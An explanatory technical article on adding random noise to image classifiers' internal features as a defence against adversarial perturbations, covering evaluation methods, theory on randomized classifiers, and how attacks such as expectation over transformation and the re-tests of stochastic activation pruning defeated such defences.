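# Adding noise to a classifier's internal features as a defence against adversarial perturbations, and what it costs in accuracy

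## Adversarial perturbations, learned features and how a defence is measured

Feature noise is a defence for neural-network classifiers, which turn an input, usually an image, into an answer through a series of intermediate vectors. The defender adds random values, most often Gaussian, to one or more of those vectors to reduce the effect of adversarial perturbations. These are small changes to an input that an attacker chooses so that the classifier answers wrongly. To a person, the altered image usually looks the same as the original. Researchers have proposed defences of this type since 2014, but they disagree about how much of the reported robustness remains when the attacker knows about the noise. Every version also loses accuracy on ordinary inputs, and this loss has to be weighed against any robustness gained.

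### A classifier in two parts

An image classifier takes an image as a vector x of pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. It computes the scores in layers, each of which combines the previous layer's outputs using learned weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), a recent study of feature noise, uses a small network with three convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights at every position in the image, and three fully connected layers. The network classifies 28×28 greyscale pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset.

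The outputs of an intermediate layer are called features, and the space of all such output vectors is the feature space. Cutting the network at that layer splits the classifier f into a function h, which computes the features from the input, and a function g, which computes the scores from the features, so f(x) = g(h(x)). Feature noise replaces g(h(x)) with g(h(x) + n). In the simplest case, n is Gaussian with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ, the noise strength, in every coordinate. Pixel noise is the special case in which h returns the input unchanged. Preble and colleagues freeze every layer up to the chosen one, which fixes h, and then retrain g for ten epochs on noisy features of unperturbed images.

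A value of σ means little without the scale of the features. Suppose someone multiplies all the features by ten and divides the first weights of g by ten. The classifier computes the same function, but noise of the same σ now has a tenth of its former effect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, encountered this problem when they added adversarial perturbations to hidden layers during training. When the hidden units had no upper bound, training made the activations so large that the perturbations had little effect. This can't happen with perturbations to pixels, because pixels have a fixed range.

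### Budgets and attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. They searched for perturbations that maximise a network's prediction error and found that the same perturbed images often misled other networks too. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defences, gives the usual formal definition. For a classifier f and an input x with correct class y, a perturbation δ succeeds if it lies in an allowed set and the highest score in f(x + δ) belongs to a class other than y. The allowed set normally contains every δ whose norm is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right without any perturbation, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right for every δ in the set.

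Researchers mostly measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms, and robust accuracies under the two are not comparable. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to the interval from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change the red, green and blue values of every pixel by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. RobustBench sets budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 steps to all of them or 127 steps to one.

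Changes this small can matter because their effects add up across inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear unit with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. If an attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output shifts by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε.

Attackers differ in what they know. In a white-box attack the attacker has the whole model, including the rule by which it draws its noise, though not the values it will draw next. In a query attack the attacker sees only the model's outputs for inputs of their own choosing. The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write as

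x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η ∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ).

Here L is a loss that grows as the classifier does worse, η is the step size, and P moves the result back to the nearest point inside the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one such step of size ε.

An attack can miss perturbations that would cause a misclassification, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The gap can be wide when a defence makes gradients vanish or fluctuate without removing the misleading inputs, which is called gradient obfuscation. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to narrow the gap. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third gradient attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and the Square Attack, which uses random search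 and up to 5,000 queries. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. For 48 of 49 published deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

Adversarial training has held up best as a defence. It trains the network on perturbed inputs that an attack generates afresh as the weights change. On MNIST handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce one type of network's error under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein measured 87.14% clean accuracy for the network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, and 44.04% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255. Later networks with more training data do considerably better. A noise defence is worth using only if it improves on adversarial training, which is much harder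 than improving on an undefended network.

### What counts as correct when the answer is random

A defender can add noise only during training, only at test time, or at both stages. Adding it only during training leaves a deterministic classifier, which gives the same output for the same input and which standard attacks can test directly. Adding it only at test time requires no retraining, but g then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. When noise is added at both stages, as in Preble and colleagues' pixel-noise comparison, g can learn to tolerate it.

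When noise is added at test time, a classifier can be right on one run and wrong on the next for the same input, so its accuracy can be measured in different ways. Let p be the probability, over draws of the noise, that the classifier gives the correct class for a particular perturbed input. An evaluator can run the classifier once and record whether it is right, or can give the input a score of p. *On the Robustness of Randomized Classifiers to Adversarial Examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) uses the second measure, with an attacker who chooses the perturbation that maximises the expected error. The defender can also run the classifier many times and return the most frequent class, which is then scored as right or wrong. Voting over noisy copies of the input is called randomized smoothing, and it also permits a provable guarantee of robustness.

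Take five test images and two classes, and suppose the attacker has already found the perturbation with the lowest p for each image.

| Image | p | One run, one draw each | Average | Majority of many draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right | 0.9 | right |
| B | 0.6 | right | 0.6 | right |
| C | 0.6 | wrong | 0.6 | right |
| D | 0.6 | wrong | 0.6 | right |
| E | 0.3 | wrong | 0.3 | wrong |
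| **Robust accuracy** | | **40%** | **60%** | **80%** |

The same classifier under the same attack scores 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on how its random draws are scored. The 40% comes from a single draw per image and is partly luck, since another run could give 60% or 80%. Over thousands of images, the one-draw score settles close to the average, but the difference between the average and the vote does not shrink. With enough draws, a vote is almost always right on an image that each draw classifies correctly with probability p = 0.6, and almost always wrong when p = 0.4. Voting therefore raises the score of a classifier that is usually right and lowers that of one that is usually wrong. The effect grows with the number of draws. At p = 0.6, a vote over five draws is right about 68% of the time, and a vote over 101 draws about 98%.

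One-draw scoring also measures robustness only against an attacker who gets a single try. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that if an attacker submits the same image N times, with fresh noise each time, the classifier is right every time with probability only pᴺ. For the five images above, robust accuracy falls to 28% after three tries and to 7% after ten. Repetition doesn't help the attacker if the defender fixes the noise in advance, because the classifier then gives the same answer to an image every time. Lucas and colleagues ran the comparison on CIFAR-10 with pixel noise, using 100,000 noisy copies of each test image. Voting with fresh noise was less robust to repeated tries than voting with fixed noise at every number of votes they tested, including 100.

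Partly because of this ambiguity, Croce and colleagues kept classifiers with random components out of RobustBench. They also noted that random gradients weaken the standard attacks, and that averaging the gradients over many draws does not always restore the attacks' strength. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to randomized defences, averaging 20 gradients per step and averaging accuracy over five runs. In seven of nine cases, robust accuracy was more than ten points below the published figure. Even these lower figures may overstate robustness, since *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports that AutoAttack did much worse than simpler averaging attacks on classifiers that transform their inputs at random. A robust accuracy for a noisy classifier is therefore hard to interpret without the attack, the number of draws and the scoring rule.

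### From noisy pixels to noisy features

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt random noise as a defence. Zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed weight vector, so most noisy training images are barely harder to classify than clean ones. In the linear unit above, random steps of ±ε largely cancel and shift the output by about εm√n, whereas the attacker's aligned steps shift it by εmn, which is about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image. In their control runs on MNIST, networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under the one-step attack, about the same as with no defence.

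In the same year, Gu and Rigazio (2014) tested noise inside the network in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They generated adversarial images that misled small MNIST classifiers almost without exception. At test time, they added Gaussian noise either to the pixels alone (L1) or to the pixels and all hidden layers (L*), and averaged the predictions of 20 passes. With σ = 0.1 in L*, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, their convolutional network recovered more than 35% of the adversarial images for a small loss of clean accuracy. They had generated these images against the network without noise, but recognised that an attacker can propagate gradients through any added processing step and find new perturbations.

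They also tried noise during training. For one fully connected network, the average size of a successful perturbation rose from 0.087 without noise to 0.095 with noise on the pixels and 0.099 with noise on the hidden layers too. Error on clean inputs also rose, from 1.65% to 1.8% and 2.0%.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, help explain why noise can defeat adversarial images made in advance. They added pixel noise of varying strength to 125 adversarial images per network and to the originals, with 100 noisy copies of each. The adversarial images filled sizeable regions of pixel space, and moving all of them out took noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation. The originals were far more stable. Noise can therefore return an adversarial image to its correct class without changing how most clean images are classified, but a classifier's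 tolerance of random noise is no evidence that it will resist a new attack.

Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, re-examined the Gu and Rigazio defences on VGG19, a large convolutional network, using six attacks and 35,104 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly. They added a variant with noise only in the hidden layers. To their surprise, pixel noise alone did best overall. On average across the attacks, it recovered the most adversarial images at a setting where about 94% of the clean images were still classified correctly, compared with about 91% for the variants with hidden-layer noise.

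This is weaker evidence against feature noise than it appears. Gu and Rigazio had not specified where in a layer the noise went, and Potdevin and colleagues chose to add it to the weights, not the features. They also used the same σ for pixels and weights in L*. The weights tolerated a σ of only about 0.0005, which is negligible on pixels ranging over 255 steps, so L* behaved like the variant with no pixel noise. The attacks again targeted the undefended network, so they don't show how any of the variants would fare against an attacker who took the noise into account.

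Researchers still turned to features. If noise fails because it rarely points in a direction that matters, as the dot-product argument suggests, the defender can choose its directions and strengths, and a network's features offer more to work with than raw pixels do. An early attempt, *Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jin, Dundar and Culurciello, 2015), built randomness into the network without choosing these. It assumed that the perturbation resembles white Gaussian noise, which a perturbation aligned with the weights does not. *Parametric Noise Injection* (He, Rakin and Fan, 2019) made the noise trainable. Preble and colleagues measure how perturbed inputs displace the features at a chosen layer, and give the noise the most variance in the directions of greatest displacement. They reason that g then learns to ignore those directions, while low variance in the directions that separate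 the classes keeps the classes from overlapping.

In their tests on Fashion-MNIST, pixel noise with σ = 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 did about as well as shaped feature noise against weak and moderate attacks. Shaped noise at the second convolutional layer did better against strong attacks, and combining it with milder pixel noise (σ = 0.25) worked better than either alone.

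## What noise in a hidden layer does to a decision

A classifier answers correctly when its margin is positive, the margin being the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Write m(z) for the margin as a function of the features z = h(x). Feature noise n changes the margin by roughly the dot product of n with the gradient ∇m:

m(z + n) ≈ m(z) + ∇m(z)·n.

If the coordinates of n are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the dot product is also Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖∇m‖, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. The probability that a single noisy draw gives the correct class is therefore

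p ≈ Φ( m / (σ‖∇m‖) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use the same approximation to analyse how noise at a given layer affects clean accuracy.

In this linear model, m/‖∇m‖ is the distance from z to the decision boundary in feature space, so p depends only on how many σ away the boundary is. Rescaling the features rescales that distance, so σ has to be judged relative to the scale of the layer's features.

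Only the part of the noise that lies along ∇m affects the decision, so most of it is wasted, as it is on pixels. A change δ to the input moves the features by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of h (the matrix of its partial derivatives), and so changes the margin by about ∇m·Jδ. An attacker picks the δ within the budget that makes this as negative as possible, so much less of the change is wasted. Noise added at test time doesn't change J or ∇m, so the attacker can lower the margin just as far as before.

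### A worked example

Take ‖∇m‖ = 1, a clean point with m = 1, and an attack that lowers its margin to −0.5. The formula gives these chances of a correct answer on a single draw:

| σ | Clean point (m = 1) | Attacked point (m = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 40.1% |

At σ = 0.5, noise raises accuracy on the attacked point by 15.9 percentage points and lowers it on the clean point by 2.3. But noise also causes errors on points that would have survived the attack. If the attack lowers another point's margin only to +0.5, the network without noise still classifies it correctly every time, while the noisy network does so in 84.1%, 69.1% and 59.9% of draws at the three values of σ. At each σ, the loss at a margin of +0.5 equals the gain at −0.5. With equal gradients, noise therefore raises average robust accuracy only if more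 attacked points lie just on the wrong side of the decision boundary than just on the right side.

The gain also shrinks as the attack gets stronger. If the attacker can push the margin to −2, a single draw is right 2.3% of the time at σ = 1 and almost never at σ = 0.5. An attack that stops as soon as the class changes leaves the margin barely below zero, where a single draw is right almost half the time. Testing a noise defence on the smallest perturbations that fool the network without noise therefore makes the defence look better than it is.

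When m is negative, p never rises above one half, however large σ is. A majority vote over enough noise draws then returns the same class as the network without noise, so the fooled point stays misclassified. A lasting gain must come either from training, which can enlarge the margin relative to its gradient, or from averaging over the noise, which can change the decision only if the margin is not linear.

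### Where the linear model fails

Many networks are built from units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. The margin of such a network is exactly linear in the noise as long as the noise switches no unit on or off and doesn't change which wrong class scores highest. Small noise causes few such changes, but larger noise causes many, and the linear formula is then only a rough guide.

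Nguyen and colleagues state a related assumption, that small noise leaves the network's output unchanged on average. They count an attack as successful if the mean output favours a wrong class, so every adversarial perturbation of the original network also succeeds against the noisy one. They propose feature noise as a way to mislead attackers who search for such perturbations by querying the model, and their argument does not require the noise to remove any of them.

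Curvature breaks this assumption. To second order, the average margin under noise is

E[m(z + n)] ≈ m(z) + (σ²/2) tr(∇²m(z)),

where tr(∇²m) is the sum of the second derivatives of m over all the features. Small contributions can add up. With 500 features, σ = 1 and a second derivative of 0.004 in each feature, the correction is +1, which lifts an average margin of −0.5 to +0.5. If the second derivatives are negative, the correction lowers the margin by the same amount, and a clean point can become wrong.

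A one-dimensional case shows the same effect without the approximation. Suppose the classifier is right everywhere on a line except in a pocket between 0 and 1, and an attacker moves a point from −1 to 0.5. With σ = 1, noise moves the attacked point out of the pocket in 61.7% of draws, so a majority vote corrects the error. The same noise moves the clean point into the pocket in only 13.6% of draws. With σ = 0.5, the attacked point leaves the pocket in just 31.7% of draws, and the vote stays wrong. Noise can correct such an error only if the noise is wide compared with the pocket and the surrounding region belongs to the correct class.

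A vote can also help when there are more than two classes. Suppose the "cat" score for an attacked image of a cat is slightly below the scores for two dog breeds, which rise and fall almost together. With noise, the network might output "cat" in 48% of draws and each breed in 26%. "Cat" then wins the vote, even though the margin is negative and p is below one half.

### Noise during training as a penalty on sensitivity

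Noise during training can change both the margin and its gradient. With two classes and the usual logistic loss, ℓ = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the network assigns the correct class a probability of q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Expanding the loss to second order and averaging over the noise removes the first-order term, because the noise has mean zero, and leaves

E[ℓ(z + n)] ≈ ℓ(z) + (σ²/2) [ q(1 − q)‖∇m‖² − (1 − q) tr(∇²m) ].

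The first term in the brackets, the Jacobian term, penalises a margin that reacts strongly to small changes in the features. The second, the curvature term, favours a margin whose average over nearby features exceeds its value at the noise-free features. In a piecewise linear network, the second derivatives are zero inside each piece, so only the Jacobian term remains unless the noise moves the features into another piece.

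Training on noisy features therefore resembles training on clean features with a penalty on sensitivity, whose strength is set by σ². If the features have no fixed scale, training can reduce the penalty by enlarging them. When the output of h grows by a factor of c and the first weights of g shrink to match, ‖∇m‖² falls by a factor of c², so activations ten times as large reduce the Jacobian term to a hundredth of its size. This does not weaken the attack. The same change to the pixels still moves the margin by the same amount, because J grows by a factor of c while ∇m shrinks by the same factor.

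Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same effect when they applied adversarial perturbations, rather than random noise, to unbounded hidden units. They also tried rotating the hidden vector, which works at any scale because a rotation moves longer vectors further. They could train networks this way, but the regularising effect was much weaker. In networks whose units saturate, perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input. A defender can also stop the network from escaping the noise by freezing h, as Preble and colleagues do, or by normalising the features to a fixed scale before adding the noise.

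Even with a fixed scale, the noise affects training less as the network learns to tolerate it. The weight q(1 − q) is 0.25 at the decision boundary and 0.007 at m = 5. Once nearly every noisy draw falls on the correct side, more training with the same σ does little to push the boundary further away. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a similar effect in adversarial training of logistic regression, where the implicit penalty on the weights can disappear once the predictions are confident enough.

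Training noise must therefore disturb the margin about as much as the attack does, which requires a lot of noise for ℓ∞ attacks. If noise of strength σ is added to the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, with values scaled from 0 to 1, it typically shifts the margin by σ‖∇m‖, where the gradient is now taken with respect to the pixels. In the linear model, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can shift the margin by up to 1.74‖∇m‖, reached when all 3,072 entries of the gradient have the same magnitude. Matching that shift would take σ = 1.74, more than the whole range of a pixel. Against an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, σ = 0.5 is enough. This helps explain why the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on random noise of the attack's maximum size remained almost undefended.

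### Interleaved noise injection

In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) apply the same expansion to noise on training images. For Gaussian noise, they get the clean loss plus σ²/2 times the trace of the loss's second-derivative matrix. They call the whole correction a curvature penalty. In the two-class formula above, that correction includes both the Jacobian term and the curvature of the margin, so the two treatments differ only in terminology.

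They also treat impulse noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white with equal probability. If x is a pixel value between 0 and 1 and the noise replaces a share s of the values, the average change is s(½ − x). This is not zero, so a first-order term remains, equal to s times the dot product of (½ − x) with the gradient of the loss. They interpret this term as Jacobian regularisation by bounding it with the length of the gradient. The bound is correct, but the term can be negative, and training can lower it without shortening the gradient.

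Wiemann and colleagues propose alternating five training passes through the data on clean images with one on noisy images. Sudden switches can make the updates unstable, so they rescale each noisy update to 0.4 times the size of the gradient in the last clean pass. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, this lowered a convolutional network's error on clean images from 25.7% to 24.9% with Gaussian noise and 24.8% with impulse noise. The standard errors were 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the improvement is modest. Mean error on images with blur, weather effects, compression and other common corruptions fell more clearly, from 52.6% to 47.5% with Gaussian noise and 49.3% with impulse noise.

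With Gaussian noise, increasing the factor that scales the noisy updates from 0.4 to 2.0 lowered the corruption error further, from 47.5% to 43.5%, but raised the clean error from 24.9% to 26.9%. The best type of noise depended on the architecture. On ImageNet, a convolutional network gained most from impulse noise, while a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, gained most from Gaussian noise.

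Wiemann and colleagues tested on clean images, corrupted images and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, but not on adversarial attacks. They also added noise only to the pixels, not to hidden features. Their results are evidence that well-timed training noise need not reduce clean accuracy, but we can't infer from them how it affects robustness to adversarial perturbations. According to the linear calculation, an attack gets most of its strength from aligning with the network's gradient, which common corruptions are not chosen to do.

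### Can a randomized classifier beat every deterministic one?

Theorems comparing randomized and deterministic classifiers appear to contradict each other because they make different assumptions about the attacker and about which deterministic classifiers to allow. They all assume a white-box attacker and measure a classifier's risk, its average probability of error under the worst perturbations. Feature noise fits this framework because each noise value n gives a deterministic classifier g(h(x) + n), so adding noise amounts to picking one of these classifiers at random.

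Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that choosing at random between two classifiers can be better than using one deterministic classifier. Their result is for two classes and a deterministic attacker who incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each unit of probability moved. Suppose h₁ is any deterministic classifier and h₂ is the best classifier against the attacker's best attack on h₁. A mixture that uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise has a strictly lower penalised risk than h₁ alone, provided that α is below 1 and above both λ and 1 − λ. A similar result holds when the penalty is for the distance moved.

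The argument depends on the penalty λ for attacking. An attack that fools only h₂ succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is less than λ, so the attacker loses more than it gains. Without the penalty, this deterrent disappears. The theorem also gives a different mixture for each h₁, which is a weaker result than showing that a single mixture beats every deterministic classifier.

Pinot and colleagues built such a mixture from an adversarially trained network and a second network trained on adversarial images made against the first. On CIFAR-10, the mixture reached 55% robust accuracy under PGD adapted to it at 8/255, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for adversarial training. These figures need caution because *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that later work found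 the existing methods for building such mixtures more vulnerable than first claimed.

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition for when a mixture, which picks a classifier at random from a set, beats the best classifier in that set. At each input, the matching penny gap is the probability of drawing a classifier that at least one allowed perturbation can fool, minus the highest probability that any single allowed perturbation fools the classifier drawn. The name comes from a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The mixture's risk under attack equals the average risk of its members minus the average gap. The mixture therefore beats the best classifier in the set exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average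 risk and the lowest risk in the set.

At one extreme, the data consist of a single point, and the mixture draws from linear classifiers whose boundaries lie at distance ε from it, in every direction. Each classifier can be fooled, but no perturbation fools more than one of them, so every classifier has risk 1 and the mixture has risk 0. At the other extreme, the boundaries are parallel, and a perturbation that fools one vulnerable classifier also fools the other vulnerable ones. The gap is then zero, and the mixture does no better than its best classifier.

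In the linear model, each draw of feature noise n adds a constant ∇m·n to the margin m. This shifts the decision boundary without turning it, so the same perturbation lowers the margin the most for every draw. Randomness alone can help only if different draws are vulnerable to different perturbations, which requires noise that changes the direction of the margin's gradient as well as the margin's value.

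Even a positive gap is an advantage only over the classifiers in the mixture. For two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that every randomized classifier has a deterministic counterpart at least as robust. Let r(x) be the probability that the randomized classifier answers "class 1", and build a deterministic classifier that answers "class 1" whenever r(x) exceeds a threshold t. The risk of the randomized classifier is at least the average risk of these threshold classifiers over all t from 0 to 1. At least one threshold classifier has a risk no higher than that average, so it is at least as robust as the randomized classifier.

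The best threshold need not be one half, so the theorem does not show that a majority vote is always better than a single draw. Suppose the two classes are equally common and every attacked image gets its correct class in 40% of draws. Single draws then score 40% on average, and a majority vote scores zero. With a threshold of 0.3, the classifier always answers "class 1" and scores 50%, which meets the guarantee but is useless in practice.

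The threshold classifier may also not belong to the designer's original set of classifiers. Computing r(x) for a noisy network takes many passes, and a single network of the same size may be unable to reproduce the result. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that mixing finitely many two-class classifiers has no advantage over using a single one if the original set is closed under unions and intersections of decision regions. The set of all measurable classifiers meets this condition, but the set of linear classifiers does not. In one of their examples, with four data points, every linear classifier has a risk of at least 1/3, while an equal mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4.

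With more than two classes, randomization can beat every deterministic classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely points, each of a different class, arranged in a ring. The attacker can move any two neighbours to a common location, but never three points. A deterministic classifier must give one answer at each common location, so it can protect only one of each pair of neighbours. It can therefore protect at most two of the five points, and its risk is at least 3/5. A classifier that chooses between the two neighbouring classes with equal probability at each common location is right half the time on every point, so its risk is 1/2.

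This ring cannot occur with only two classes. Neighbouring points conflict only if their classes differ, so the classes would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with five points. For finite sets of data points, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues identify three structures in the pattern of overlaps, at least one of which must be present for randomization to help. One is a ring of more than three points, but this is not sufficient. In a ring of four, a deterministic classifier can already reach a risk of 1/2 by protecting two opposite points. They also construct distributions in which the advantage of randomization approaches 1/2.

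Part of such an advantage may remain without fresh randomness at test time. A randomized classifier can be made deterministic by taking a majority vote over random draws fixed in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that, with high probability, the resulting classifier's adversarial loss is closely related to that of the randomized one. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has.

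These results don't show that Gaussian feature noise achieves the gain possible with randomization. The best classifier for the ring of five randomizes only where the attacker can confuse two classes, and it uses probabilities fitted to the data. But Gaussian noise in a hidden layer randomizes the answer wherever the features lie within a few σ of a boundary, even on clean inputs.

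## How an attacker who knows the model averages the noise away

Feature noise randomizes the attacker's gradient as well as the classifier's answer. The network draws a new n for every run, so each PGD step follows the gradient for a different draw. Outside the linear model, the direction of that gradient changes with n. PGD can then keep changing direction and fail, even when the budget contains a perturbation that would work on nearly every draw.

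### Expectation over transformation

A white-box attacker can generate as many noise draws as necessary. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses them to follow the gradient of the expected loss. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker takes T draws n₁, …, n_T at each step and computes

∇ₓ E[ L(g(h(x) + n), y) ] ≈ (1/T) Σₜ ∇ₓ L(g(h(x) + nₜ), y).

Consider the gradient entry for a single pixel. Over the draws it has some mean, which is the signal, and some standard deviation, which is the noise. Averaging T independent draws leaves the mean alone and divides the standard deviation by √T, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows by a factor of √T. A ratio of 0.2 per draw becomes 1 with 25 draws. For an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only signs, the ratio determines how often each sign is right if the gradient noise is roughly Gaussian:

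| Draws per step (T) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance of the right sign | Net progress, compared with a noise-free step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 58% | 16% |
| 25 | 1 | 84% | 68% |
| 100 | 2 | 98% | 95% |

Taking many small steps also averages out some of the noise. If the true gradient hardly changes over 25 single-draw steps, the errors partly cancel, and the total movement has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.8. A long attack with one draw per step can therefore be stronger than a short attack with ten draws per step. Readers need to know both the number of steps and the number of draws per step to judge an evaluation.

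The attacker's averaging should also match the defender's. If the defender averages the network's outputs over several draws of the noise before choosing a class, the attacker can average the outputs first and differentiate the loss of that average. Däubener and Fischer (2022) use this attack in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*. They note that the resulting gradient equals the average of the single-draw gradients when the loss is linear in the outputs, but generally differs from it for the usual cross-entropy loss.

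### Stochastic activation pruning

The best-known test of these ideas concerns stochastic activation pruning (SAP). *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a defence that needs no retraining. At each layer, SAP draws activations at random, with replacement and with probability proportional to their absolute value. It sets the activations it never draws to zero and divides each of the others by its probability of being kept. If the number of draws equals the number of activations in a large layer, an activation of average size survives about 63% of the time. One a tenth of that size survives about 10% of the time, and SAP then multiplies it by about ten. The division keeps the expected value of every activation unchanged, so SAP in effect adds zero-mean noise to the features, with a strength that depends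 on the activations.

On CIFAR-10, SAP lowered a small network's clean accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3%. Under an iterative attack with an ℓ∞ budget of four pixel levels out of 255, Dhillon and colleagues reported 76.7% robust accuracy with SAP and 31.0% without it. The attacker averaged ten draws per step, but moved each pixel one level at a time and so took only four steps.

They also tried adding Gaussian noise of constant σ to the activations of the same pretrained network, and found no robustness. They left open why SAP worked when other kinds of randomness did not.

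Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from the same conference, including SAP. They judged that seven relied on gradient obfuscation, and they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Against SAP, they averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step and ran the attack until it converged. Robust accuracy fell to 9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 (about 4/255) and to 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255). Even when they counted an image as correct if any of ten runs gave the right class, accuracy at the larger budget stayed below 10%.

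Dhillon and Carlini (2020) correct this result in a less widely known paper, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. They report that the re-test used a weakened version of SAP, which omitted the original defence's averaging of outputs over many passes. To keep clean accuracy near 83% without the averaging, Carlini had doubled the number of activations drawn at each layer, which prunes fewer of them. With the prescribed number of draws and an average over 100 passes, the 2018 attack no longer worked. At a budget of 0.031, it could steer fewer than half of the images to a chosen wrong class, even after more than 10,000 steps.

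But Dhillon and Carlini soon broke SAP. They found that perturbations made against the unpruned network made SAP predict the chosen class 70% of the time. They then ran each image forward through the pruned network but computed the gradient as if nothing had been pruned. Averaging ten noisy gradients per step had failed, but this attack, which used a single noise-free gradient per step, reduced robust accuracy to 0.1%.

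An attacker can make the same substitution against additive feature noise by taking the gradient at n = 0. This gradient has no random error, but it may point in the wrong direction if the network behaves differently without its noise. SAP was especially vulnerable because it left a pretrained network's weights unchanged. Dhillon and Carlini warn that in many cases a substituted gradient makes an attack worse, so an evaluator has to try the attack with and without the substitution.

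### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five patterns in a defence's results that suggest gradient obfuscation. Each is a relationship between results that could not occur if the attacks were working properly.

| Warning sign | What it detects |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do better than iterative attacks | The iterative search is getting stuck, since more steps should only help |
| Attacks without gradients do better than white-box attacks | The gradients are misleading, since a white-box attacker could run the other attack too |
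| Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images | The attack itself is at fault, since an unlimited change can fool any classifier |
| Random sampling within the budget finds perturbations that gradient attacks miss | Misleading inputs exist, but the gradients do not lead to them |
| A larger budget does not increase the attack's success | The attack is not using the extra room, since the larger budget contains the smaller one |

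The original SAP results already showed a version of the second sign. At four pixel steps, perturbations made against the unpruned network, without knowledge of the pruning, reduced SAP's accuracy to 50.8%, while the attack on SAP itself reduced it only to 76.7%. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to iterative attacks on SAP being noisy and computationally demanding, but did not treat it as a reason to doubt the higher figure.

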